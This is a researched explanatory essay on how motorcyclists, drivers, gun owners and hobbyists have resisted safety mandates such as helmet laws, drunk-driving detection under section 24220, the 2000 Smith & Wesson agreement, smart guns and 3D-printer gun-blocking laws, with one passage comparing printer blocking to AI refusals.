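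Kristen Mertz and Harold Weiss (2008) used another method to separate the effect of Pennsylvania's helmet-law repeal from changes in traffic. They compared head injuries with injuries to the rest of the body, which helmets do not affect. In the two years after the repeal, deaths from head injuries rose by 66% and other motorcycle deaths by 25%. If the 25% rise reflects growth in riding, head-injury deaths rose by about a third relative to the amount of riding.

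Michigan's results were less favourable to helmet laws. From April 2012 the state let riders aged 21 and over go without a helmet if they had extra medical cover and either two years' experience or safety training. Patrick Carter and colleagues (2017) compared the year before the change with the year after, using police crash reports and trauma centre records. Helmet use among riders who crashed fell from 93.2% to 70.8%. Among injured riders treated at trauma centres, the share with a head injury rose from 43.4% to 49.6%, and the share needing brain surgery rose from 3.7% to 6.5%. But the share of crashed riders who died barely changed, from 3.3% to 3.2%.

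That last figure supports the riders' case less than it appears to. The same study found that going without a helmet raised the odds of death in a crash by about 84%. Given the drop in helmet use, that would raise the death rate only from 3.3% to about 3.9%. Michigan has a few thousand motorcycle crashes a year, so chance can easily hide a difference of six deaths per thousand crashes. The surgery figures suggest that the change caused more serious injuries among riders, even in a year when the death rate showed no effect.

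California began requiring all motorcyclists to wear helmets in January 1992, after riders had held off such a law for a quarter of a century. Jess Kraus and colleagues (1994) found that deaths fell from 523 in 1991 to 327 in 1992. Some of the drop came from people riding less, which supports the riders' complaint that the law spoils something they value.

Medical evidence does not support some of the riders' arguments. In Pennsylvania they said that helmets make spinal injuries more likely, but according to *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*, medical experts answered that there was no evidence for this. None of these studies refutes the riders' main argument, which ABATE expressed by saying that wearing a helmet "should be a matter of adult choice". A rider can accept all the Florida figures and still believe this. Riders also ask why the state requires helmets when it permits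 motorcycling itself, which kills far more people per mile than driving does. Hospital bills are a real cost to others, but they result from motorcycling itself as well as from riding without a helmet, and defenders of helmet laws seldom say how large the bills would have to be to justify a ban on either.

Jones and Bayer think that American defenders of helmet laws were too reluctant to argue for paternalism. Riders treated the social-cost argument as a pretext, and public-health officials seldom said openly that the state may protect adults from a bad choice. In *Paternalism in Historical Context*, Weston (2023) follows the British debates on helmets and seat belts from the 1950s to the early 1980s. He finds that open acceptance of some paternalism helped the laws pass, as did arguments about social cost and a sense, after ten years of regular debate, that the laws were inevitable.

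In Britain, unlike in America, helmet laws were easier to pass than seat belt laws. Parliament made helmets compulsory in 1973, but belts took until 1983, because the charge of paternalism did more damage when the law would affect most adults. British riders had their own martyr in Fred Hill, a pensioner who was repeatedly jailed for refusing to pay his helmet fines and died in custody in 1984, but the law stayed in place. Hill was as committed as anyone in ABATE, but he had to persuade a single national legislature, while American riders could lobby fifty state legislatures.

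### Section 24220 and the "kill switch"

In January 2019 a drunk driver going the wrong way on a Kentucky interstate killed Issam and Rima Abbas and their three children. Congress put the family's name on a measure that became section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law. The section required NHTSA to write a standard, within three years, for technology in new passenger cars that stops drunk people from driving. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, reproduces the definition. A qualifying system may "passively monitor the performance of a driver" and accurately identify impairment, passively detect an illegal level of alcohol in the blood, or do both. It must also be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". NHTSA takes "passively" to mean that the people in the car do not have to do anything.

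Opponents call this a kill switch, which suggests that somebody else can shut off the car. Social media posts in 2026 warned that the government would be able to do so from 2027. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both rejected that claim. The definition doesn't mention remote control, the police or the government. The date is also wrong, because the law gives carmakers at least two years to comply after NHTSA issues a final rule, and NHTSA has not issued one.

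The Federalist (2023), a conservative magazine, defended the label on the narrower grounds that any mechanism that can disable a car because of how it rates the driver is a kill switch, whoever controls it. The label is partly accurate on that reading, because Section 24220 calls for a device lock that would act on an automated assessment, with no officer or court involved. The word "limit" is also vague. If the system detects drink before the car moves, it can keep the car still, but NHTSA has not decided what it should do when a drunk driver is already on a motorway, where stopping in the lane could cause a crash.

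People who agree about drunk driving are divided over privacy. *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026), a fact sheet from Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), says the law does not authorise anyone to collect, store or share driver data, and MADD says it rejects any technology that would give the government access. Jay Stanley of the ACLU wrote soon after the law passed that Congress had left regulators so much latitude that the result could be "a privacy disaster". Both statements can be true because the law's definition of the technology neither authorises nor forbids recording the driver's eye movements.

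In November 2023 Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, offered an amendment to cut off money for carrying out section 24220, and the House rejected it by 201 to 229. A second attempt in January 2026 lost by 164 to 268. According to the summary in the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026), the second amendment used the phrase "kill switch". Carscoops reported that 160 Republicans and four Democrats supported Massie, while 57 Republicans and 211 Democrats voted against him. Massie's side had lost 37 votes in just over two years, and about a quarter of the Republicans who voted in 2026 opposed him.

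They then turned to House committees. In May 2026 Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, tried to repeal section 24220 through the House's new highway bill, but the transportation committee voted him down, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250*. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a transport funding bill that banned spending on developing the rule, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reported. The 34 to 27 vote was on the whole bill, so it does not show how many members cared about the ban, which could not take effect unless the full House and the Senate agreed. In July Perry introduced a separate repeal bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, citing privacy and cost, according to McGreevy's Fox News article *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come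 installed with a 'kill switch.'* (2026).

The November elections made repeal less likely. Democrats, who had supplied most of the votes that saved section 24220 in January, won the House. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the transportation committee, has said he will not start the highway bill from scratch. The version the committee approved in May left out Perry's amendment.

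The politics differ from 1974 partly because drunk drivers also endanger other people. In 2023, crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people, about 30% of all American road deaths, and many of the dead were passengers, pedestrians or people in other cars. Victims' families have been able to organise through MADD since 1980, and CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles* credits MADD's 15-year campaign with some of the January margin. Drivers have no equivalent group opposing the technology. The opposition consists mainly of members of Congress and conservative media, and the technology has not yet stopped their supporters from starting a car.

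Carmakers have been less hostile to alcohol-detection technology than they were to air bags. Their safety coalition has worked with NHTSA since 2008 on sensors that measure alcohol through breath or touch, and Mary Barra, who runs General Motors, said in 2023 that the technology would be "good for everyone". MADD estimates that it would cost a few dollars a car if it can use a camera that already watches for drowsiness, and $150 to $200 with a breath sensor. Either is a small part of the price of a new car, so carmakers have little reason to fund a revolt against the technology.

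### Why there is still no rule

Congress's deadline passed in November 2024. In the critical column *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, Fix (2026) noted in late October 2026 that NHTSA had not formally proposed a standard. So the opponents have lost nearly every vote but still do not face the rule. The delay comes from the engineering and from an older law that requires NHTSA's car standards to use practicable, objective tests. The same requirement held up air bags in 1972 because of a problem with the test dummy. NHTSA is now building a device that imitates a drunk person's breath so that it can test every car the same way.

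MADD says the technology already exists and points to suppliers that have announced alcohol detection, including one whose system will appear in two Japanese models in 2028. NHTSA told Congress in February 2026 that its reviews had found no product on sale that detects a drunk driver both accurately and passively. Both can be right, because a supplier can announce a system well before it is reliable enough to install in every car in the country.

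NHTSA is so cautious because Americans drive so much. The agency warned that even a detection system with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, and a simple calculation gives a bigger number. Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, so a system that wrongly stopped a sober driver on one trip in a thousand would do so about 227 million times a year, or roughly once for each licensed driver. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that there were 127 million drunk-driving trips in 2020. Even if the system caught every one of them, it would stop nearly two sober drivers for each drunk one.

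That calculation is probably too harsh. Errors should cluster among drivers who have had a drink but are under the limit, and a driver who has had nothing might almost never trigger an alcohol sensor. But a camera that infers drunkenness from eye movements could mistake tiredness or illness for drink. NHTSA said in a January 2024 notice that distinguishing between kinds of impairment was still a problem. So how often the device would bother a sober person depends heavily on which technology the agency chooses.

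A version of this lock is already in use without much protest. Courts and state agencies order people convicted of drunk driving to install an ignition interlock, which makes the driver blow into a tube before the car will start. NHTSA considers it proven to prevent drunk driving among these drivers. The interlock is far more intrusive than anything section 24220 would allow, but it applies to people who have already put others at risk. Section 24220 would put a lock in everybody's car, though the great majority of people never drive drunk. If the new lock keeps a sober parent from starting the car outside a school even once a year, Congress could again hear complaints from drivers who belong to no organized group.

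## How have gun owners checked gun makers as well as lawmakers?

American gun owners have used their clubs, magazines and national lobbies against gun companies as well as Congress. In 2000, owners and dealers boycotted Smith & Wesson, one of the country's best-known handgun makers, because it had agreed to safety terms with the Clinton administration. In 2014, angry owners pressured two shops into dropping plans to sell a pistol that would fire only near its owner's watch. In both cases customers punished companies for accepting safety measures, though companies usually hope for customers' support in opposing them.

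### Why no federal agency can recall a gun

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sets safety standards for most things Americans keep at home, but Congress left guns out of its remit in 1972. The Consumer Product Safety Act gives the CPSC no authority over any article that would be subject to the tax in section 4181 of the tax code. Makers and importers pay this tax to TTB, a Treasury bureau, at 10% on pistols and revolvers and 11% on other firearms, shells and cartridges. The commission can therefore act on a gun safe that a child can open, but not on a pistol that fires when dropped.

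The exclusion applied only to that Act. The commission also enforces the Federal Hazardous Substances Act, and in 1973 its chairman, Richard Simpson, told a conference that it could probably ban bullets under that law. When the gun writer Neal Knox asked about this, the commission replied that Simpson had only been giving an example of a power that people might overlook. A Chicago group, the Committee for Hand Gun Control, then petitioned the commission to ban handgun ammunition. According to NRA-ILA (2023), the NRA's lobbying arm, the commission refused, the group sued, and a federal court ordered the commission to consider a ban. In May 1976, with NRA-ILA pressing for it, Congress barred the commission from making any "ruling or order that restricts the manufacture or sale of firearms" or ammunition.

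Some states regulate guns as products. Massachusetts has rules on the strength of a handgun's trigger pull, and California requires laboratory tests. But makers decide whether to recall a gun. Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), its annual report to investors, dates its latest recalls, both voluntary, to 1987 and 1992.

The Consumer Federation of America argues that excluding guns from the Consumer Product Safety Act is indefensible because they kill nearly twice as many Americans as all household products combined. That comparison overstates what a product regulator could do, because most gun deaths are suicides and homicides in which the gun works as its maker intended. The better argument is that guns that fail injure owners, police officers and bystanders. Some reformers would give the commission power over defects but not over who may buy a gun. GovInfo's *Consumer Product Safety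 Act* index lists bills introduced in both chambers in 2026 that would remove the exclusion.

Owners and makers both wanted the exclusion, so it is weak evidence about which group leads the other. Owners had their own reason to distrust a safety regulator with power over guns, because the one serious attempt to use such power had aimed to ban handgun ammunition.

### The agreement of March 2000

By early 2000 Smith & Wesson faced about thirty lawsuits, most from cities that wanted gun makers to cover the cost of shootings. Its British owner, Tomkins, wanted to sell the company, but the lawsuits put buyers off (O'Connell and Barrett 2002, *Smith & Wesson Retools Image as Lawsuits Falter*). In December 1999 the Clinton administration also threatened a class action on behalf of some 3,200 public housing authorities. Ed Shultz, the company's chief executive, had come from the furniture business.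 According to The Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, an account from the gun-control side, he agreed to talk only in complete secrecy, and officials met him at airports around the country.

The two sides announced their agreement on March 17, 2000. The Treasury Department's *Clinton Administration and State and Local Governments Reach Breakthrough Gun Safety Agreement* lists the terms, which included a lock and other child-safety features on every gun. Within three years, every new design would fire only for an authorised person, and the company would spend 2% of its revenue on developing that technology.

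Other terms governed sales. To keep selling Smith & Wesson guns, dealers would have to hold each gun until the buyer passed a background check, stay out of gun shows unless every seller there ran checks, and have their staff pass an exam. A customer buying several guns could take one home and would have to wait two weeks for the rest. The company would cut off dealers whose guns turned up at a disproportionate number of crimes, and a five-member commission, on which the company had one seat, would oversee the agreement. The administration justified these conditions with an estimate that 1.2% of dealers sold 57% of the guns used in crimes.

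In return, the cities and counties that signed promised to drop Smith & Wesson from their lawsuits, and federal officials agreed to ask police forces to favour its guns. Brady, the gun-control group that had organised many of the lawsuits, calls the result a major victory in *Smith & Wesson Settlement*. But in *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker*, the Violence Policy Center, another gun-control group, called the settlement a sham, partly because the company already supplied trigger locks with all its handguns.

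### The boycott

Three days after the announcement, NRA-ILA's *The Smith & Wesson Sellout* (2000) accused the company of "craven self-interest". Gun Owners of America, a smaller and less compromising lobby, called for a boycott the next day. According to The Smoking Gun, the NRA instigated the boycott. O'Connell and Barrett report that the association gave out the company's phone and fax numbers and Shultz's email address, and that many hostile messages followed. Campaigners on web forums carried out much of the rest of the campaign.

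Dealers probably did as much damage as customers. Sanford Abrams, a Baltimore dealer who sat on the NRA's board, took the company's revolvers off his shelves and stopped ordering more. At the NRA's annual meeting that spring, many visitors avoided the company's booth or covered it in boycott stickers. Customers can't buy a gun that shops refuse to stock, so it is unclear from the sales figures how much of the damage came from users' anger and how much from dealers'. The dealers were also defending their own businesses, because the agreement would have put conditions on how they ran them.

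Smith & Wesson gained little from the reform side. When the backlash began, the company started arguing with gun-control lawyers over the details, and the lawyers persuaded the cities to hold off. Only Boston formally dropped the company from its suit. Shultz resigned in October 2000.

### How much of the fall was the boycott?

Audited accounts that Saf-T-Hammer (2001) filed after buying the company show that net sales fell 37%, from $112.0 million in the year to April 2000 to $70.7 million in the following year. Industry officials estimated that retail sales had fallen 40% to 60% by the autumn of 2000. That estimate is consistent with the accounts, because the accounts also include police, foreign and non-gun sales, which the boycott hardly affected.

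But Smith & Wesson was shrinking before it signed anything. Its handgun output halved from 680,717 in 1995 to 343,064 in 1998, according to *As Bottom Falls Out of Market, Handgun Production Hits 30-Year Low*, an Associated Press story published by Fox News. Crime had fallen, federal background checks had begun, and the number of licensed dealers had dropped from 284,000 to 104,000. NRA-ILA's *Associated Press Handgun Prediction Premature?* (2001) fairly objected that the story measured the industry's decline from 1993, a peak year, which made the decline look worse.

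The market was still weak in 2001. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported that sales at a large Georgia gun shop were about 20% lower than the year before. If the whole market had fallen that far, Smith & Wesson's sales would have been about $90 million, leaving $19 million of its $41 million fall attributable to the boycott. One shop is thin evidence for a national figure, though, and a rival's experience suggests that the boycott had a larger effect. Hausman's production tables for the magazine *Small Arms Review* show that Smith & Wesson's annual pistol output fell from 220,780 to 90,406 between 1997 and 2000, while that of its competitor Sturm, Ruger rose from 174,627 to 233,598. Some of that shift may have come before the agreement, but a shrinking market can't explain it.

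Tomkins paid an estimated $112 million for Smith & Wesson in 1987 and sold it for $15 million in May 2001, when the buyer also took on a $30 million debt to Tomkins. Los Angeles Times' *Start-Up Acquires Smith & Wesson* (2001) attributes the low price to the boycott and the pending lawsuits. The boycott can account for only part of the loss, because the business was declining and the lawsuits were deterring buyers before the boycott. It probably determined when Tomkins sold and on what terms, but Tomkins had wanted to sell anyway.

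Smith & Wesson's sales recovered to $98.5 million in the year to April 2003, according to its *Form 10-KSB* (2003). A year earlier, the company had attributed the recovery partly to returning dealers and customers, but also to a surge in demand for guns after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### What the owners objected to

The boycotters said they objected mostly to the agreement, not the locks. Handloader's *Smith & Wesson*, an article in a magazine for people who make their own ammunition, complained that company executives had taken information from meetings of gun makers into secret talks with the government. It also objected to a British-owned company telling American dealers how to run their shops. Bob Curtis, a gun owner in Kansas, bought a Brazilian revolver instead and told O'Connell and Barrett that his choice was about freedom, not money.

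The NRA also claimed that the dealers' rules would cover every gun in the shop. Smith & Wesson insisted that the buyer's safety exam, at least, applied only to its own products. Other terms gave the NRA's claim some support. The version of the dealers' code published by HUD, the housing department that led the talks, barred dealers from selling semiautomatic assault weapons. Smith & Wesson did not make any, so that clause could only affect other companies' guns.

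Later events support the view that owners cared more about who imposed the locks than about the locks themselves. The new owner, Saf-T-Hammer, was a small company that made gun locks, and it planned to put its trigger lock on Smith & Wesson guns. Smith & Wesson also kept developing a gun that would fire only for its owner, with about $1.3 million in federal research money in the year to April 2002. Most dealers still returned. Robert Scott, a popular former sales executive who now ran the company, went to the NRA's 2001 meeting wearing a badge that read "American Made, American Owned", and assured retailers that he was committed to gun owners' freedoms. The Bush administration had indicated that it would not enforce the agreement. In 2002 the NRA's magazine welcomed the company back.

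Some owners disliked locks of any kind. *Dropping a loaded gun* (Rawlins and Stoker, 2002) attributes the company's isolation to its failure to show dealers and customers why its actions mattered. Better publicity might have kept a few of them, but it probably could not have persuaded dealers to accept rules they had not agreed to.

### Did the boycott scare off other makers?

No other gun maker signed. Glock's general counsel joined the secret talks in February 2000 but left in early March. He and Shultz disagreed about whether a gun that recognises its owner was feasible. After the announcement, Glock considered signing but refused within days. O'Connell and Barrett report that Glock largely wanted to stay out of the controversy.

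Andrew Cuomo, who led the talks as housing secretary, later gave a different explanation. He wrote that the other makers expected George W. Bush to win the presidency and give them legal immunity, so they could wait. Congress did pass a law in 2005 that shields gun companies from most suits over the criminal misuse of their products. Both explanations are plausible, and either would have led a cautious executive to the same decision, so it remains uncertain how much the boycott deterred other makers.

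Some officials suspected the rest of the industry of organising the punishment. At least six states opened antitrust investigations, according to the Associated Press' *Gun Industry Punishment Probe Grows*. The Federal Trade Commission investigated for three years and closed its file in August 2003 for lack of evidence, according to IndustryWeek's *U.S. Regulators Call Off Antitrust Probe Of Gun Industry* (2003). Its spokeswoman said this did not settle whether anyone had broken the law.

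### Smart guns and New Jersey

A smart gun, or personalised handgun, has a lock that opens only for an authorised user, which is meant to make the gun useless to a thief or a child who picks it up. The Armatix iP1, a German .22-calibre pistol, detects a radio chip in a wristwatch. It fires when the watch is within ten inches (OutdoorHub, *New Jersey Lawmakers Propose Rehaul of “Smart Gun” Law*). Other designs read a fingerprint or a face.

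In 2002 New Jersey passed a law on smart guns. About three years after the state's attorney general found that one was on sale anywhere in the United States, New Jersey shops would be allowed to sell civilians no other kind of handgun. The bill's sponsor, state senator Loretta Weinberg, wanted to encourage research and manufacture. But in WGBH's *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014), David Kopel, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, pointed out that nobody would want to sell the gun that took away New Jersey buyers' choice.

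Two shops, one in California and one in Maryland, tried to sell a smart gun in 2014. Andy Raymond, who co-owned the Maryland shop, Engage Armament, thought the pistol might suit people who would not otherwise keep a gun at home because of their children. Both shops received many angry calls and messages, and Raymond reported several death threats, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014). Both shops backed down. Customers are free to refuse to buy, but not to make death threats, and it is impossible to know which influenced the shops more.

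The law made this kind of pressure easy because the first sale by a single retailer would trigger a rule for the whole state. Owners could block the rule by frightening or shaming whichever shop went first, without having to outvote anyone in New Jersey.

The pistol would not have triggered the mandate. Brady's campaign arm had sued in May 2014 to make the attorney general rule that it did. According to NRA-ILA's *New Jersey Attorney General Issues Report* (2014), he found in November that the iP1 did not meet the legal definition, because anyone could fire it while the watch was close enough.

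Owners also had practical objections. The NRA's testers found the iP1 unreliable, and it cost $1,798 with its watch, according to NRA-ILA (2016). Critics quoted in Bearing Arms' *NJ gun owners dodge new 'smart gun' regs* (2014) worried about a gun that "goes click instead of bang" in an emergency, and about a state law that would prevent its owner from suing. The 2002 law also exempted handguns sold to the police, so owners could reasonably ask why the technology was ready for them but not for officers.

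Bryan Miller, who had campaigned for the New Jersey law, argued in WHYY's *A Jersey mystery* that childproof handguns would have kept the Sandy Hook killer from using the guns within his reach. That is a poor example, because the killer shot his victims at the school with a rifle, which the law did not cover. The argument is stronger for small children, teenagers and burglars who find somebody else's handgun.

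In 2019 New Jersey repealed almost all of the 2002 law. NRA-ILA (2023) called this an admission of failure, while Weinberg had said the law needed changing because of threats against shop owners. The replacement set up a commission to write performance standards and approve smart gun models. Dealers would then have to stock at least one approved model, but customers could still buy an ordinary handgun. The change removed gun owners' strongest reason to attack a shop, since selling a smart gun no longer threatens anyone else's choice. Biofire, a Colorado company, began taking orders in 2023 for a pistol that recognises its owner's fingerprint or face. In 2026 smart guns are still a small part of the market, and no state requires buyers to choose one.

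### Who pays the gun lobby?

The NRA declined to comment on Smith & Wesson's later settlement with Boston, saying it represented gun owners, not manufacturers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gunmakers not about to run up white flag*. Gun companies do give the NRA money, and Smith & Wesson itself sponsored the NRA's show. The Violence Policy Center estimated in 2011 that the firearms industry had donated between $14.7 million and $38.9 million to the NRA since 2005. The NRA took in more than $200 million in 2010 alone, so even the higher figure, spread over those years, would be a few per cent of its income. Some of this money also came from customers, whom one large retailer invited to round up their bills for the NRA. The estimate leaves out ordinary advertising and exhibition fees, though.

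The association was therefore willing to attack a company that paid it, which a front group would hardly do. But the rest of the industry also opposed the agreement. In April 2000 seven other gun makers and their trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, sued Cuomo and the state and city officials behind the agreement, according to NRA-ILA's *Lawsuit Filed Against Gun Control Conspiracy* (2000). Attacking one maker with its competitors' support is a weaker test of independence than attacking them all. Owners had quarrelled with another maker in 1989, when William Ruger suggested that Congress limit magazines to 15 rounds. In both cases a company had offered the government a restriction that owners would have to accept.

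The NRA also lobbied for gun makers' immunity from lawsuits. This helped the industry, but owners had their own reason to want it, because the Smith & Wesson case had shown that a lawsuit could push a company into accepting rules that Congress had never passed.

Money can also influence owners' views less directly. *Handloader*, which had never carried Smith & Wesson's advertising, noted that letters sympathetic to the company were appearing only in magazines that had. The editor of *Gun Tests* agreed with the boycotters, and all of the nearly 100 messages he received condemned the company's deal, but he announced in *Boycott Smith & Wesson?* that the magazine would keep reviewing Smith & Wesson's guns.

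Competition for members also limits how close the NRA can get to the makers. Gun Owners of America, which claimed 200,000 members in 2000, was ready to recruit anyone who found the NRA too soft. Some owners were stricter than either group. When a member of the Firing Line, a web forum that had promoted the boycott, posted O'Connell and Barrett's article in October 2002, several others replied that they still would not buy a new Smith & Wesson because nobody had cancelled the agreement in writing. One predicted that the NRA would regret forgiving the company so soon. These owners kept up the boycott after the NRA had called the matter closed, so they were acting independently of it. The gun-owner identity that Lacombe describes may explain why they persisted.

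A gun lobby can be independent of gun makers and still not answer to its members. In February 2024 a New York jury found that Wayne LaPierre, who had led the NRA for three decades, had misspent millions of its dollars. Unhappy members could join a rival group, just as unhappy customers could stop buying from Smith & Wesson. A few owners have gone further and made their own guns on 3D printers.

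## Who opposes making 3D printers refuse to print guns?

In 2026 New York and California passed laws meant to stop 3D printers from making guns. A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers, usually of plastic, by following a digital design. Some printers cost only a few hundred dollars, and people use 3D printers to make toys, artificial limbs and aircraft parts (Lieb, 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York*). Under both laws, shops could eventually sell only printers that check each design and reject any that would produce a gun.

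Laws that make 3D printers refuse to print guns are the closest legal parallel to a requirement that AI models refuse dangerous requests. A printer, like a chatbot, is a general-purpose machine whose users mostly want harmless things, and the rule would work by inspecting every job. The people who objected to smart guns were mainly gun owners, because the lock is on the weapon, but a lock on the printer also affects people who have never wanted a gun. In *AB 2047* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the state's bill, staff noted that printing a gun without a manufacturer's licence was already illegal there, and that limiting a machine with so many other uses was "a new step".

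### How a printer would refuse a job

A user normally starts with a file that describes the object's shape. Slicer software divides the shape into horizontal layers and converts them into instructions. The printer's built-in software, called firmware, carries out the instructions without any information about what the object is for.

A blocking system would need a library of forbidden designs, an algorithm that compares each new job with the library, and a lock that keeps the printer from starting until the job passes. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), one part of that state's law, lets the criminal justice agency keep the library and add scans of guns that police have seized. Printer manufacturers and expert software developers could use the files to build their algorithms.

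A June 2026 draft of California's bill described building the gun-blocking check into the printer's firmware, or making the printer accept jobs only from a single slicer that contained the check. The second design would shut out the open-source slicers that many hobbyists use, which anyone can modify. The draft also allowed designs that worked with open-source software, provided they were just as hard to defeat.

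Where the comparison takes place matters for privacy. Technology and civil-rights groups argued in a joint letter, quoted in the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026), that home printers are too weak to run the comparison themselves, so every job would have to go through the manufacturer's online service. The user's own computer might be able to run it instead, but each computer would then need some version of the library, and New York's law requires the agency to keep the library away from unauthorised people.

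### False alarms and missed guns

The algorithm has to look for similar shapes, because an exact comparison would miss a forbidden file that someone had altered slightly. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops software for searching by shape, told Lieb that the method was ready for this. Physna would presumably gain customers from a mandate. Finding similar parts in a catalogue is also easier than working out what an unfamiliar part is for. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told Lieb that harmless pipes could look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hanger could resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

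Public Safety Committee staff expected some errors of both kinds and found no performance standards for such algorithms, so all the rates in this example are assumptions. Suppose that 100 of every million print jobs would make gun parts, and that the designers can choose between a loose and a close match.

| Assumed setting | Gun parts blocked | Harmless jobs blocked | Gun parts as a share of blocked jobs |
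|---|---|---|---|
| Loose match: catches 90% of gun parts, wrongly blocks 1% of other jobs | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Close match: catches 50% of gun parts, wrongly blocks 0.01% of other jobs | 50 | 100 | 33% |

With the loose match, the printers would block about 111 harmless jobs for every gun part they caught. Someone who printed 200 objects a year would get about two wrong refusals a year. With the close match, the same person would get one in fifty years, but half the gun parts would get through. If only ten jobs in a million were gun parts, the loose match would block more than 1,000 harmless jobs for every gun part caught.

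Wrong refusals would affect some users more than others. A person who prints pipe fittings for a living might be blocked every week, while someone who prints chess pieces might never be. Neither state's law provides a way to appeal a wrong refusal, though regulators could add one.

Critics also expect the lock to fail to stop the people it targets. The joint letter says that altering a design enough to evade detection takes very little skill, and that people can build printers from common components. Millions of printers without the lock are already in use. Supporters can accept all this and still expect the lock to deter people who would print a gun only if it were easy, a bet that Farrar describes in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. How well the lock deters them depends on how quickly the library catches up with altered designs, because one skilled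 person can alter a design and share it with many unskilled ones.

### What the police figures count

Supporters want to act before anyone has made a gun. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored California's bill, told legislators about a man on probation for domestic violence whose printer was still running in a closet when investigators arrived in October 2025. They found two loaded guns and 35 devices for converting pistols into machine guns. Police also arrested a San Jose teenager who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in his bedroom. Existing laws against making such guns had not stopped either of them. Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg said New York's law could be "a complete game changer", as ABC7 New York (2026) reported in *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*.

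Police use the term "ghost gun" for a homemade gun without a serial number, which they can't easily trace. Police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to a federal report that Lieb cites. The report did not say how many came from 3D printers, and many ghost guns come from kits of nearly finished parts.

California police recovered three ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, or 18.5% of the guns they reported as crime guns, a category that includes guns someone merely possessed illegally. By 2023 the number recovered had dropped 23%. The governor's office puts the fall since 2021 at 37%, according to *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026).

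Printed guns may still have become more common during that decline. In 2022 California and the federal government tightened the rules on gun kits, which gave people who wanted an untraceable gun a reason to print one. Everytown found that recoveries of printed guns rose by about 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. The bill's author, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, quoted that percentage without the counts, which could be small, since a rise from 10 to 110 is also 1,000%. She also cited a raid in Santa Rosa in which police seized three printers and 167 guns. But 150 of those guns had obliterated serial numbers, so many were probably made in a factory.

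### New York's law

In May 2026, New York became the first state to ban the sale of 3D printers without blocking software. Governor Kathy Hochul's administration had put the ban in the state budget, so opponents could not defeat it as a separate bill. Washington State's legislators had already considered such a ban, according to Fabbaloo's trade-press article *New York Proposal to Regulate 3D Printers Could Disrupt Manufacturing*.

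The law leaves the hard questions to a working group of experts in fields such as 3D printing, digital security and gun regulation. The group must convene within 90 days of the law taking effect and issue recommendations within a year. The criminal justice agency then has nine months to write rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. ABC7 New York reported that the law would take effect in mid-June 2026. If each step takes the full time allowed, the ban will start in about June 2029.

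If the working group decides that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the agency doesn't have to write any rules until the group changes its mind. The group's experts can therefore postpone the ban indefinitely, so opponents have good reason to focus on them.

New York's ban also covers machines that carve an object out of a block, as well as those that build one up in layers. The blocking must catch major gun components as well as complete guns. Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), which sets out the sales ban, a buyer may obtain an unlocked printer only with both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence, and only after writing to the attorney general. Farrar adds that the same legislation makes it a felony to distribute gun-printing code without those licences.

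### Hobbyists, civil libertarians and gun groups

The Public Safety Committee's June analysis lists 34 organisations opposed to California's bill, AB 2047. Only three are gun groups, including the NRA's lobbying arm. The rest include EFF, the California branch of the ACLU, the Free Software Foundation, three hackerspaces (workshops whose members share tools), the repair company iFixit, several aerospace firms and the San Diego branch of the Democratic Socialists of America.

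These groups want different things. John Commerford, who runs the NRA's lobbying arm, told Lieb that homemade guns were a "time-honored American tradition" and that the laws restricted constitutionally protected activity. The technology and civil-rights groups argued almost the reverse, that the lock was unnecessary because California already bans unlicensed gunmaking. That argument would give legislators a reason to keep the ban, which the NRA dislikes.

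EFF and its allies worry more that once every printer has to check its jobs, a government or company could add designs other than guns to the forbidden list. Farrar cites whistles that people printed for protests against immigration raids, and repair parts that a manufacturer would like to be the only one to sell. Concern about repair parts may explain why iFixit and other repair groups joined.

Hobbyists mostly object to losing control of a tool they are used to modifying, but they also worry about cost. Adafruit, a New York company that sells electronics to hobbyists, warned about the state's draft. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* repeated the warning and said the draft would also make life harder for schools and libraries. In California, however, a teachers' union and the San Diego County School Boards Association supported AB 2047, and Moms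 Demand Action, a group allied with Everytown, cited them as evidence of broad backing.

Some of the people with the most to lose are not among the bill's 34 listed opponents. A loose online movement known as 3D2A, after the Second Amendment, favours unrestricted gun printing and shares designs on its own platforms, none of which is on the list. Their absence probably helped the coalition, because its case depends on printer owners who have nothing to do with guns.

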